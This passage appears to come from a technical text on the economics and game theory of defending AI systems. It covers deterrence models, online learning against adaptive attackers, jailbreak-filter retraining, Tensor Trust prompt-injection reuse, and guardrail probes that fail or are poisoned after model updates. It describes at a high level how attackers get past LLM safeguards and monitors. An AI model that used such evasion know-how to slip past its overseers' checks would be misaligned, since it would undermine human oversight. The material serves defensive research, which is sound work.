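*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the rule to an invented company. One of its databases is worth 100 million dollars and has a 20 percent chance of a breach, so the expected loss is 20 million. If spending z million cuts the chance to 0.2/(1 + z), the first million spent reduces the expected loss by 10 million, the second by about 3.3 million, the third by about 1.7 million and the fourth by exactly 1 million. The company stops at 4 million, which is 20 percent of the original expected loss.

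Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two families of curves S(z), the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other curves, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites two papers with exceptions. The bound requires that even a little spending has some effect, so it can fail when a defence has a large fixed cost.

The best amount to spend doesn't always rise with the chance of a breach. In one of the two families of curves, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one choice of curve, Gordon and Loeb find that spending is worthwhile only if the initial chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent.

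### What changes when the attacker reacts

Gordon and Loeb assume that spending changes how likely an attack is to succeed, but not how likely it is to occur. This is a form of the fixed-distribution assumption. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for attacks that come in bursts, but modelling bursts does not capture how attackers react to the defender's budget.

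In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) model an attacker who sees the defence and chooses how many tries to make. Each try costs c and succeeds with probability s, and the first success earns G. The attacker makes no tries if s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G), which is 9.5 percent when G is 10 and c is 1. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reduce s to this threshold the "Price of Deterrence".

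In their illustration, a success earns the attacker 10 and costs the defender 10, and each try costs the attacker 1. If the defender spends z, the chance of success per try falls from 75 percent to 0.75/(1 + z). With no spending, the attacker makes about 1.9 tries (the model allows fractions). The number of tries rises to 3.7 as spending rises to about 2.15, because the attacker needs more tries to succeed, and then falls to zero when spending reaches 6.88. The chance of a breach falls throughout, from 93 percent with no spending to 63 percent at 2.15 and zero at 6.88.

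A defender who applied the Gordon–Loeb rule to a single try would spend 1.74 and expect a total cost of 4.48, but the attacker's extra tries would raise that total to 8.61. The best choice here is to spend 6.88 to deter the attacker, which is 74 percent of the 9.28 the defender would expect to lose by spending nothing. The rule's 37 percent bound therefore doesn't hold once the attacker can react.

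The best budget in this model buys full deterrence, some protection or no protection, depending on the parameter values. A slightly different initial vulnerability in the system can change which of these is best, so the best budget may shift abruptly.

### A race to find the flaw

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, separate two things a defender can buy. Testing finds flaws before an attacker does, and incident response shortens the time that an attacker can use them. The model uses these quantities, some of whose letters had other meanings in earlier sections:

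- m, the rate at which the defender finds and fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it;
- μ, the rate at which the defender repairs the system after a compromise;
- a, the attacker's search effort;
- r, the productivity of that effort, so that the attacker finds the flaw at rate ra;
- v, the attacker's gain per unit of time that the system stays compromised;
- c, the attacker's cost per unit of effort, paid in advance.

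A rate of 2 means an average wait of half a unit of time. The defender chooses m and μ first, and the attacker sees them and then chooses a, as under the commitment rule.

The two sides then race to find the flaw. The attacker gets there first with probability ra/(ra + m), and the compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The attacker increases a until another unit of effort earns only what it costs:

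vrm/[μ(ra + m)²] = c.

Solving for a gives the attacker's best reply:

a* = [√(vrm/(cμ)) − m]/r, or zero if this is negative.

The condition for deterrence comes from the attacker's first unit of effort. When a is close to zero, extra effort earns vr/(mμ) per unit. If this is no more than c, searching isn't worthwhile, so the attacker stays away when

mμ ≥ vr/c.

Doubling the speed of discovery deters attackers as much as doubling the speed of repair. The threshold for deterrence is higher when the target is more valuable or the attacker's search is more productive, and lower when the search costs more.

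If the defender doesn't reach the threshold, the probability of compromise is 1 − √(mμc/(vr)). This probability falls whenever m or μ rises, but the attacker's effort may not fall. Suppose v is 16 and r, c and μ are all 1. Raising m from 1 to 4 increases the attacker's effort from 3 to 4, while the probability of compromise falls from 75 to 50 percent. An increase in attempts after a defender expands a testing programme therefore doesn't show that the money was wasted.

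Repair deters attackers in this model because their gain depends on how long the compromise lasts. The model fits an attacker who uses a hijacked assistant to send spam until someone stops it. But a thief who copies a password file gets the whole gain, V, at once. Repairing the system afterwards does not deter the thief, so the defender needs m to be at least Vr/c.

### Why the best budget may leave attacks profitable

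Suppose v is 4, r and c are both 1, and a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time. Both m and μ start at 1. Another unit of discovery costs 1.5 and another unit of repair costs 2. Majumdar and Chavan did not fit these illustrative numbers to data on attacks.

Deterrence requires mμ to be at least 4. The cheapest way to reach 4 is to raise m to about 2.309 and μ to about 1.732. The next table compares this budget with spending nothing extra and with the budget that minimises the defender's total cost.

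| | m | μ | Chance of compromise | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Best budget | 1.089 | 1.633 | 33% | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Full deterrence | 2.309 | 1.732 | 0% | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

With the best budget, the attacker still expects a profit of about 0.27 and gets in one time in three. The expected compromise time, counting cases with no compromise as zero, is 1/3 × 1/1.633 = 0.204, and multiplying this by 8 gives the expected loss of 1.63. Full deterrence would cost another 2.03 but save only 1.63.

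Small changes give the same result. Just short of deterrence, another unit of discovery would save the defender 1 and cost 1.5, while another unit of repair would save about 1.33 and cost 2. A defender who had bought full deterrence could therefore reduce the total by buying less of both. Deterrence would be the best choice if discovery cost no more than 1 per unit or repair no more than 0.25.

A defender who counts only the number of compromises can miss the benefit of cheaper repair. If the unit cost of repair fell from 2 to 1.7, the defender would buy more repair and slightly less discovery. The chance of compromise would still be one in three, but the expected compromise time would fall from 0.204 to 0.188.

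### Whether testing can find everything

The investment model concerns a single flaw. Majumdar and Chavan also consider a defender who repeatedly tests for and repairs flaws against a finite set of attacks. They prove that the defender will eventually have a working defence against every attack if each attack that still lacks one has at least some fixed chance of being discovered in every round, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them.

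Suppose there are N attacks and each has at least a probability ε of discovery per round. The chance that a particular attack is still open after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that any of them is open is at most N times this, which is no more than N × e^(−εt). To bring it down to δ, it is enough to test for

t = ln(N/δ)/ε rounds.

If there are 1,000 attacks and each has a 1 percent chance of being found per round, ln(20,000)/0.01, or 991 rounds, are enough to find them all with 95 percent confidence. Ten times as many attacks would require only 230 more rounds. Halving the chance of discovery to 0.5 percent for the original 1,000 attacks would about double the number of rounds, to 1,981. The number of rounds therefore depends more on how hard the hardest attacks are to find than on how many attacks there are.

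The chance of finding an attack depends on how the defender divides the testing. Suppose only a human team can find a certain attack. If the team works in one round out of ten and finds the attack in 5 percent of those rounds, the chance per round is 0.5 percent. Some attacks may be too hard for any of the defender's testers to find, just as the weaker models that Kurakin and colleagues tried could not find some attacks on Gemini 4 Argon. Incident reports can reveal some of the attacks that testing misses, but only after those attacks have done harm.

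Covering every attack takes far fewer rounds of testing when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round tests one of 1,000 attacks at random. If a repair covers only the attack just tested, covering all of them takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair covers a whole family, it takes about 519. If repairs sometimes fail, full coverage takes longer but is still reached, as long as failed repairs don't damage earlier protection.

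Keeping old repairs working is harder for a language model than for ordinary software, because further training can weaken safeguards that the developer didn't mean to change. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of known attacks that every new version must block and harmless inputs that it must let through. They built a small demonstration that checks such requirements with Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If a model's answers vary from one try to the next, a single successful retest is weak evidence that a repair still works. At 300 tries per repair, checking 1,000 old repairs takes 300,000 tries after every update.

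The result is weaker when the set of attacks keeps growing, for example because developers allow longer conversations or connect new tools. Suppose two new attacks become possible in each round and the defender covers the oldest open one. Every attack is eventually covered, with the hundredth covered in round 100. But the number of open attacks grows by one each round, so an attacker could always find one that works.

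### When a defence costs accuracy

The game in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* treats a different expense, the accuracy on ordinary inputs that an operator gives up by choosing adversarial training. If Δacc is the accuracy lost on those inputs, Δrob the accuracy gained under attack, and both classifiers cost the same to run, defending is worthwhile only if the attacker can alter more than a share

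Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob)

of all inputs. On published results for CIFAR-10, this threshold was about 17 percent for the models of Mądry and colleagues and about 10 percent for a later group of models. For the later group, one trained version was best when attacks made up between 10 and 30 percent of inputs, and another, which gave up more ordinary accuracy for robustness, was best above 30 percent. The operator is therefore also choosing how much protection to buy.

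This game has a deterrence threshold too. Suppose an attempt costs the attacker 1, a failure costs another 1, and a success earns 19. The attacker then breaks even when 10 percent of attempts succeed. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still failed on about half of the attacked images, far too many to deter this attacker. The paper argues that attack costs are usually small compared with the gains, so a rational attacker will alter every input within reach. The operator's decision then depends on the share of inputs the attacker can reach, which may be as low as 1 percent.

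The thresholds assume that all errors are equally serious, and they come from a game in which neither side sees the other's choice. But the game does account for lost legitimate use, which Majumdar and Chavan's investment model omits. They use a collection of harmless inputs to limit how much legitimate use a repair may disrupt, but they don't include the remaining loss in the budget. In the worked example, extra discovery costs 1.5 per unit and is worth buying only below about 1.56. If the resulting repairs blocked legitimate use worth 0.1 per unit of discovery, the cost would rise to 1.6, and the defender should spend only on faster repair.

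### One attacker, known costs and a visible budget

Majumdar and Chavan assume a single attacker. With several, a budget that deters one may not deter another. At the rates in the table that deter an attacker with v = 4, an attacker with v = 16 would still succeed half the time. When several attackers search at once, it is also more likely that one of them finds the flaw before the defender does. If each attacker finds the flaw at the same rate as the defender, a single attacker finds it first half the time, and one of three attackers does so three quarters of the time.

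The defender must also know v, r and c. A modest mistake does less damage here than in the two-route example, where overestimating the switching cost by 5 percent made the attacker change routes completely. If a defender buys full deterrence for v = 4 but v is really 5, the attacker resumes attacking but puts in only a little effort. The chance of compromise is then about 11 percent, and the expected loss is about 0.49. The loss rises gradually because the attacker can choose any amount of effort.

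That changes if the attacker must pay a fixed cost before starting. With the best budget in the table, the attacker's expected profit is about 0.27. A start-up cost of 0.3 would deter this attacker, and the defender would lose only the 1.40 spent. If the start-up cost fell to 0.2, the chance of compromise would rise from zero to one in three.

The third assumption is that the attacker can see m and μ. Companies seldom publish how quickly they find flaws, and an attacker may learn about a bigger testing budget only by failing. Suppose the defender pays for full deterrence, but the attacker believes that both rates are 1 and chooses an effort of 1. The attacker gets in about 30 percent of the time, and the defender's total cost is 4.82, compared with 4.00 with no extra spending. Under the same mistaken belief, the best budget gives a total of 3.74. A defender who can't show attackers that the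 protection exists should therefore be reluctant to pay for deterrence. All these totals depend on the estimated harm from a compromise.

### How AI changes the cost of searching

The defender's threshold depends on the ratio of v to c/r, where c/r is roughly the attacker's cost of finding a flaw. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak roughly measure this quantity. AI systems that can search for flaws may lower it by making each unit of effort cheaper or more productive.

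*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can greatly reduce the fixed costs of attacking ordinary software. Attackers have to analyse a program and build a working exploit however many people use it, so they have concentrated on widely used programs. Suppose this work costs 50,000 dollars and each user is worth 10 dollars to the attacker. A program with 10,000 users is worth attacking, but one with 1,000 users isn't. If AI reduces the cost to 5,000 dollars, both are worth attacking. The operator of the smaller program may have had no attacks for years despite spending nothing on deterrence, and would find no warning of the change in the logs.

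Making software flaws cheaper to find need not increase attacks proportionally. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that attackers exploited a software flaw in 20 percent of breaches, compared with 22 percent for misused credentials and 16 percent for phishing. The security company Mandiant found that 33 percent of a different set of incidents began with an exploited flaw. Many of these flaws were probably already known and had repairs that the victims had not installed. An attacker who can use an old flaw has less reason to pay for a new one, even at a lower price. The paper concludes that AI may help defenders most by shortening the time to repair.

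Majumdar and Chavan's model also favours repair when attacking costs little. In one experiment, with unit costs of 0.6 for discovery and 1.2 for repair, they reduced the attacker's cost c to 0.125. The defender then did best by spending only on faster repair, for a total cost of 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who could spend only on discovery. When attackers search hard enough to find most failures before the defender does, it is better to invest in repair, which limits how long they can exploit those failures.

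In the worked example, halving c from 1 to 0.5 raises the cost of full deterrence from 3.43 to 6.30. The best budget again includes no spending on extra discovery. The chance of compromise rises from 33 to 53 percent, and the defender's total cost rises from 3.03 to 3.93.

The same tools can help the defender find flaws. If they also halve the price of extra discovery, the chance of compromise under the best budget returns to one in three, but the total cost is still 3.78 because the defender has to buy more discovery. The total returns to 3.03 only if the testing already in place also finds flaws twice as fast at no extra cost. If the defender waits to adopt the new tools while attackers use them, the total cost is 3.93.

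## Changing the defence while attackers learn

A defender who updates a system every week makes the same kind of choice many times. In each round, which may be a message, a day or a release, the defender picks a defence, sees some of the resulting losses and revises the choice. Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such repeated choices, including how well a rule for revising them can do when an opponent controls the losses.

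An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of attacks in advance, so the defender's actions don't change later attacks. A program that works through a list of old exploits is one example. An adaptive adversary chooses attacks in response to what has already happened, as a spammer does by watching which messages arrive and rewriting the rest.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the defender's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option against the same attacks. Suppose three attacks in the two-route example come by A, B and A, and the defender covers A, A and B. The defender loses 1 + 6 + 10 = 17. Always covering A would have lost 8, so the regret is 9, or 3 per round. With a good rule, the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

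### Why predictable updates fail

A defender who moves the protection after every recount alternately loses 6 and 10. Basing each choice on the whole log to date instead of the latest counts, which game theorists call fictitious play, helps only a little if the attacker can work out the result. The attacker then always uses whichever of A and B is uncovered. The share of attacks that use A settles at the break-even point of 5/14, and the defender covers A in 9 rounds out of 14. These are the minimax proportions, but the average loss is 7.43 instead of 4.21 because the attacker can predict each choice.

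Every predictable rule loses at least 6 per round against such an attacker. But for any sequence of attacks, one of the two fixed routes would have lost an average of 4.21 or less per round. The regret is therefore at least 1.79 per round, however long the game lasts, and the defender has to randomise to reduce it.

### Multiplicative weights

Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights*, analysed a rule that adjusts the odds of choosing each option after each round.

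1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the attack, multiply each option's weight by 1 − ε × (its loss ÷ the largest possible loss), where ε is a step size of at most 1/2.

The third step applies to every option, including those the defender didn't use. In the two-route example, the defender can work out both losses after learning which route the attacker used.

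The next table shows three rounds with ε = 0.5. The attacker knows the odds but not which route the defender has drawn, and picks the more damaging attack.

| Round | Chance of covering A | Attack | Expected loss | New weight of A | New weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | A | 5.50 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 65.5% | B | 4.28 | 0.665 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 58.3% | A | 4.75 | 0.632 | 0.238 |

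In the first round, the attack on A would cause a loss of 1 if A is covered and 10 if B is covered. The weight on covering A becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 and the weight on covering B becomes 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the chance of covering A rises to 0.95/1.45, or 65.5 percent. The average expected loss over the three rounds is 4.84, already well below 6.

With n options, T rounds and a largest possible loss of M, the best step size is √(ln n/T), provided this is no more than 1/2. The average expected loss is then at most

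(average loss of the best fixed option on the same attacks) + 2M√(ln n/T).

The proof compares the total weight of all the options with the weight of the best one. In each round, the total shrinks in proportion to the defender's expected loss, while the best option's weight shrinks only in proportion to that option's own loss. Since the total includes the best option's weight, it can't fall below it, so the defender's losses can't stay far above those of the best option.

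In the two-route example, the last term is 0.53 after 1,000 rounds and 0.17 after 10,000. The best fixed route loses at most 4.21 on average, so the defender's average expected loss approaches 4.21 or less. If attackers kept to last year's pattern, with 80 percent of attacks on A, this loss would approach 2.0. The defender therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how many attackers respond to the defence, which was the difficulty in choosing between the minimax defence and always covering A.

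The guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. A defender who revised the odds once a week would need 19 years to complete 1,000 rounds. Adding options matters much less, since going from 2 to 1,000 roughly triples the last term.

### What regret leaves out

Regret compares the defender's performance with that of a fixed defence against the attacks that occurred, but a different defence would have drawn different attacks. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning for this reason. A defender can even achieve low regret by provoking attacks so severe that every defence does equally badly.

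The problem arises with the attacker who prefers A as long as the defender covers it less than 75 percent of the time. If the defender covers A with 74 percent probability in every round, all attacks come by A and the expected loss is 3.34 per round. Always covering A would have lost only 1 per round against those same attacks, so the regret is 2.34 per round. But if the defender had always covered A, the attacker would have switched to B and the loss would have been 6 per round.

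A defender using multiplicative weights would respond to the attacks on A by raising A's coverage past 75 percent. The attacker would then switch to B, and the defender would lower A's coverage again. With small steps, the coverage stays close to 75 percent, about 5/14 of attacks use A, and the average loss is 4.21. This defender has almost no regret but loses 0.87 more per round than the one who held the coverage at 74 percent.

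Arora and colleagues propose a different measure. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the defences used, and let f_t be the loss in round t, which may depend on every defence so far. Ordinary regret against a fixed defence y is the expected value of

Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y),

where the attacker has still reacted to the defender's actual choices. Policy regret is the expected value of

Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y),

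where the attacker reacts to y from the start. In both cases, y is the fixed defence that makes the difference largest. With an oblivious adversary, the two measures are the same.

No rule can guarantee that policy regret per round shrinks to zero against every adaptive adversary. The proof uses an attacker who remembers the defender's first move. Some defence has a probability p above zero of being the rule's first choice. If the defender starts with it, the loss is 1 in every later round. Otherwise, the loss is 0 in every round. The expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always using any other defence would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero, because the defender's choices after the first round don't affect the loss. An attacker who steals a model's parameters from a badly protected first release has a similar lasting advantage.

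The guarantee holds again if the attacker reacts only to the last m rounds. The defender divides time into blocks longer than m, keeps one defence throughout each block, and then updates the odds using the block's average loss. If m is 2 and a block lasts 20 rounds, only the first two rounds of the block reflect the attacker's reaction to the previous defence. The defender doesn't need to know m exactly. Learning in blocks is slower, however. For a choice among a fixed number of defences, halving the guaranteed gap takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for ordinary regret.

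In the two-route example, the defender's options should include odds of covering each route as well as single routes. If the defender could only cover A or cover B for a whole block, the attacker would find the other route, and the best constant choice would lose 6. If the options include coverage levels such as 65, 70 and 74 percent, the defender can learn that 74 percent works best against this attacker. A short trial of each defence would not show this if attackers took longer than the trial to react.

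### Retraining on new attacks

Most operators who update their defences retrain a filter on recent attacks instead of adjusting odds. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. They retrained it every week, using its own decisions as labels for the new data. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1 percent, this reduced missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent. Retraining with human labels gave an equally good result.

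The method needs enough labelled data at the start. When the first detector was trained on only one week of labelled data and then labelled its own data once a month, it caught 95.6 percent of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent, barely more than the 95.5 percent it caught without retraining. The method also depends on attacks changing gradually. When two automated attack methods were missing from its training data, the detector retrained weekly caught only 10 percent of the successful attacks from one and 14 percent from the other.

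For such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that looks for harmful answers after the model has given them. It checks whether the same disguise also works for other harmful requests. It caught 51 and 79 percent of the successful attacks from the two methods. Because it cannot prevent the first harmful answer, its main use is to alert the defender.

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. Their date-stamped attacks show how jailbreaks changed in 2023 and would have been the same whatever detector the researchers ran. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can keep up with an oblivious adversary.

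A defence can also be updated from a single example of an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a defence one successful jailbreak from each of six strategies and used a language model to write about 1,000 variations per strategy as training data. The best filter then reduced attack success by 99.6 percent on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6 percent on variants the researchers had prepared to imitate attackers' adjustments. These variants were also fixed in advance, so nobody was revising attacks against the updated filter.

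Results from live use began to appear in 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a filter at Sangfor, a security company that employs some of them. Staff first confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, and the system keeps mainly those that are hard for the current filter to classify. It retrains the filter on these and all earlier samples, then checks whether the filter has become worse at handling earlier threats before releasing it.

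Between April and June 2026, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. In the six cases described in detail, an update took 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These are the company's own figures, and the times are measured only from when staff begin confirming a threat. If an attack goes unnoticed for three weeks, saving two days on the repair makes little difference to the total harm.

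Retraining can also let more legitimate requests through. The original filter caught 97 percent of harmful requests framed as role-play, but it also blocked 67 percent of harmless ones. In an experiment, the new method cut the share of these harmless requests blocked to 1.7 percent without catching fewer harmful ones.

Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of the process, partly because this makes it harder for an attacker to feed the system bad examples. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead describes a system that automatically collects jailbreak datasets and research papers at regular intervals, such as every week or month. Automatic collection requires less work, but an attacker who can publish a dataset may be able to influence the defence.

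### Repairs against people who react

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied repairs to defences against people who could change their attacks. They used 563,349 records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a language model that guards their account and try to break into other players' accounts. Each player can read every attack on their own account.

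After a successful attack, further attacks from the same family succeeded 52 percent of the time before the player changed the defence and 22 percent of the time afterwards. Attack success against other players hardly changed, at 25 percent before and 26 percent after. In the 203 cases that allowed a direct comparison, attack success fell by 24.5 percentage points more against repaired accounts than against others (95 percent interval 13 to 36 points). The repairs helped, but many were narrow or incomplete. The exact text that had broken the defence still worked 36 percent of the time after the change, down from 86 percent.

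The records also helped players attack others. Within a week, players reused 10.0 percent of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03 percent of similar attacks that were circulating but had not reached them. They reused failed attacks much less often, even when the model's reply had looked like a success. Of the reuse in the two weeks after an attack, 81 percent came on the first day.

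A defender who delays showing people the attacks against them might therefore reduce copying, but would also delay repairs. Among players who returned within a week, 32 percent had changed their defence within an hour. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether describing an attack's technique, without showing its full text, would help people make repairs while giving attackers less to copy.

### Rotation, delayed responses and bans

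Defenders can also make attackers' knowledge less useful by rotating detectors. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes a pool of neural networks to detect falsified sensor readings. The operator combines their decisions and periodically replaces the networks so that an attacker's knowledge of the old ones becomes outdated. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) compares choosing the next grid configuration by highest estimated value with drawing one at random. The attacker in this paper trains on measurements from earlier configurations, so a defender who always chooses the highest value may keep giving the attacker similar measurements to learn from.

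A fixed rotation schedule has the same weakness as the other predictable rules. Rotation also helps little if one attack gets past every detector in the pool, which often happens with mixtures of image classifiers.

Delaying visible responses deprives attackers of the feedback that helped them so much in the tests of MELON. An operator can delay account suspensions, although a language model can't hold back every answer for a day. If a suspension immediately follows a blocked message, the attacker knows which message caused it. Suspending many accounts together a week later makes the cause harder to identify, but the accounts can do harm until then. The delay is worthwhile only if slowing the attackers' learning prevents more harm than the accounts do while they remain active.

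Account bans work mainly by raising the attacker's costs. If an operator bans an account after an average of 20 tries and a new account costs 10 dollars, each try costs the attacker an extra 50 cents. This deters someone who expects to earn 30 cents per try. The determined attackers in the earlier cost example expected to earn 199 dollars per try, so a new account would have to cost almost 4,000 dollars to deter them.

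Bans can also hurt honest users. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Requiring three alarms before a ban reduces the chance of a wrongful ban to about 8 percent, but gives attackers more tries.

### Repairs that later updates undo

An update to one part of a system can weaken a defence in another part. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines this problem in probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag a prompt when its score reaches a threshold. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version and left the probe unchanged.

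The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would then flag about 151,000 of them instead of 10,000.

A common check would have missed the problem. It measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, and that rate barely changed in the affected cases. If an update raises all scores by the same amount, their order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

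In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target. The defender then has to protect the stored prompts. When an attacker replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7 percent of harmful prompts. The threshold is meant to flag ten prompts in the stored set, and the ten planted prompts account for all of them.

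Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controls the model update itself. For one of three kinds of harmful content, this attacker reduced detection in three of five runs without setting off either of two checks, one on the order of the scores and one on the estimated false alarm rate. A test with labelled harmful prompts of each kind caught the attack, but the researchers added this test only afterwards.

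Majumdar and Chavan recommend testing a defence against a collection of known attacks and harmless inputs. This helps only if the defender reruns the tests after every update, including updates unrelated to security. As they point out, a defence can start to fail a test that is still in the database.

Small losses can also add up. Sangfor's system can release an update if no score on an earlier threat falls by more than 5 points (out of 100) from the previous version. Five updates that each lowered the same score by 4 points would all be allowed, and the score would fall by 20 in total. This didn't happen in the published results, but comparing each new version's scores with the best earlier scores, as well as the previous version's, would guard against it.

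### Signs that call for a different rule

Some signs that attackers are reacting also help the defender choose which rule to use next. One such sign is a fall in blocked attacks without a fall in harm. Suppose a filter blocks 900 attacks in one month and 300 in the next, while users report 100 successful attacks in both. The share of known attacks that succeed has risen from 10 to 25 percent. The defender should stop using blocked attacks to estimate frequencies and have people review a random sample of the messages that the filter lets through. If one in 10,000 of those messages is an attack, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three. Until the defender has better estimates, it is safer to use the minimax rule or plan for a wide range of frequencies.

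Another sign is that new types of attack follow each update. If a defender releases an update every four weeks and new types appear at random times, about a quarter of them should first appear in the week after a release. At least 9 out of 12 would appear in that week by chance about once in 2,500 cases. The defender should first check that the update didn't just make older attacks easier to notice, for example by running the new detector on stored traffic. If the attacks really are new, the defender needs a rule that predicts the attacker's reply, such as the commitment rule or adversarial risk analysis, and should give each defence longer before judging it.

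The third sign is that a few persistent accounts have most of the successes. In Tensor Trust, players who had made no attacks in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that had succeeded against them than one that had failed. For players who had made 50 or more attacks, the difference was 17.4 points. A single average success rate describes neither group well. The defender can keep using past frequencies for the many accounts that make a few simple attempts, and model the persistent attackers separately, with their own gains, costs and number of tries. Some persistent attackers may have several accounts, so the defender should look for shared payment details or near-identical messages before counting attackers.
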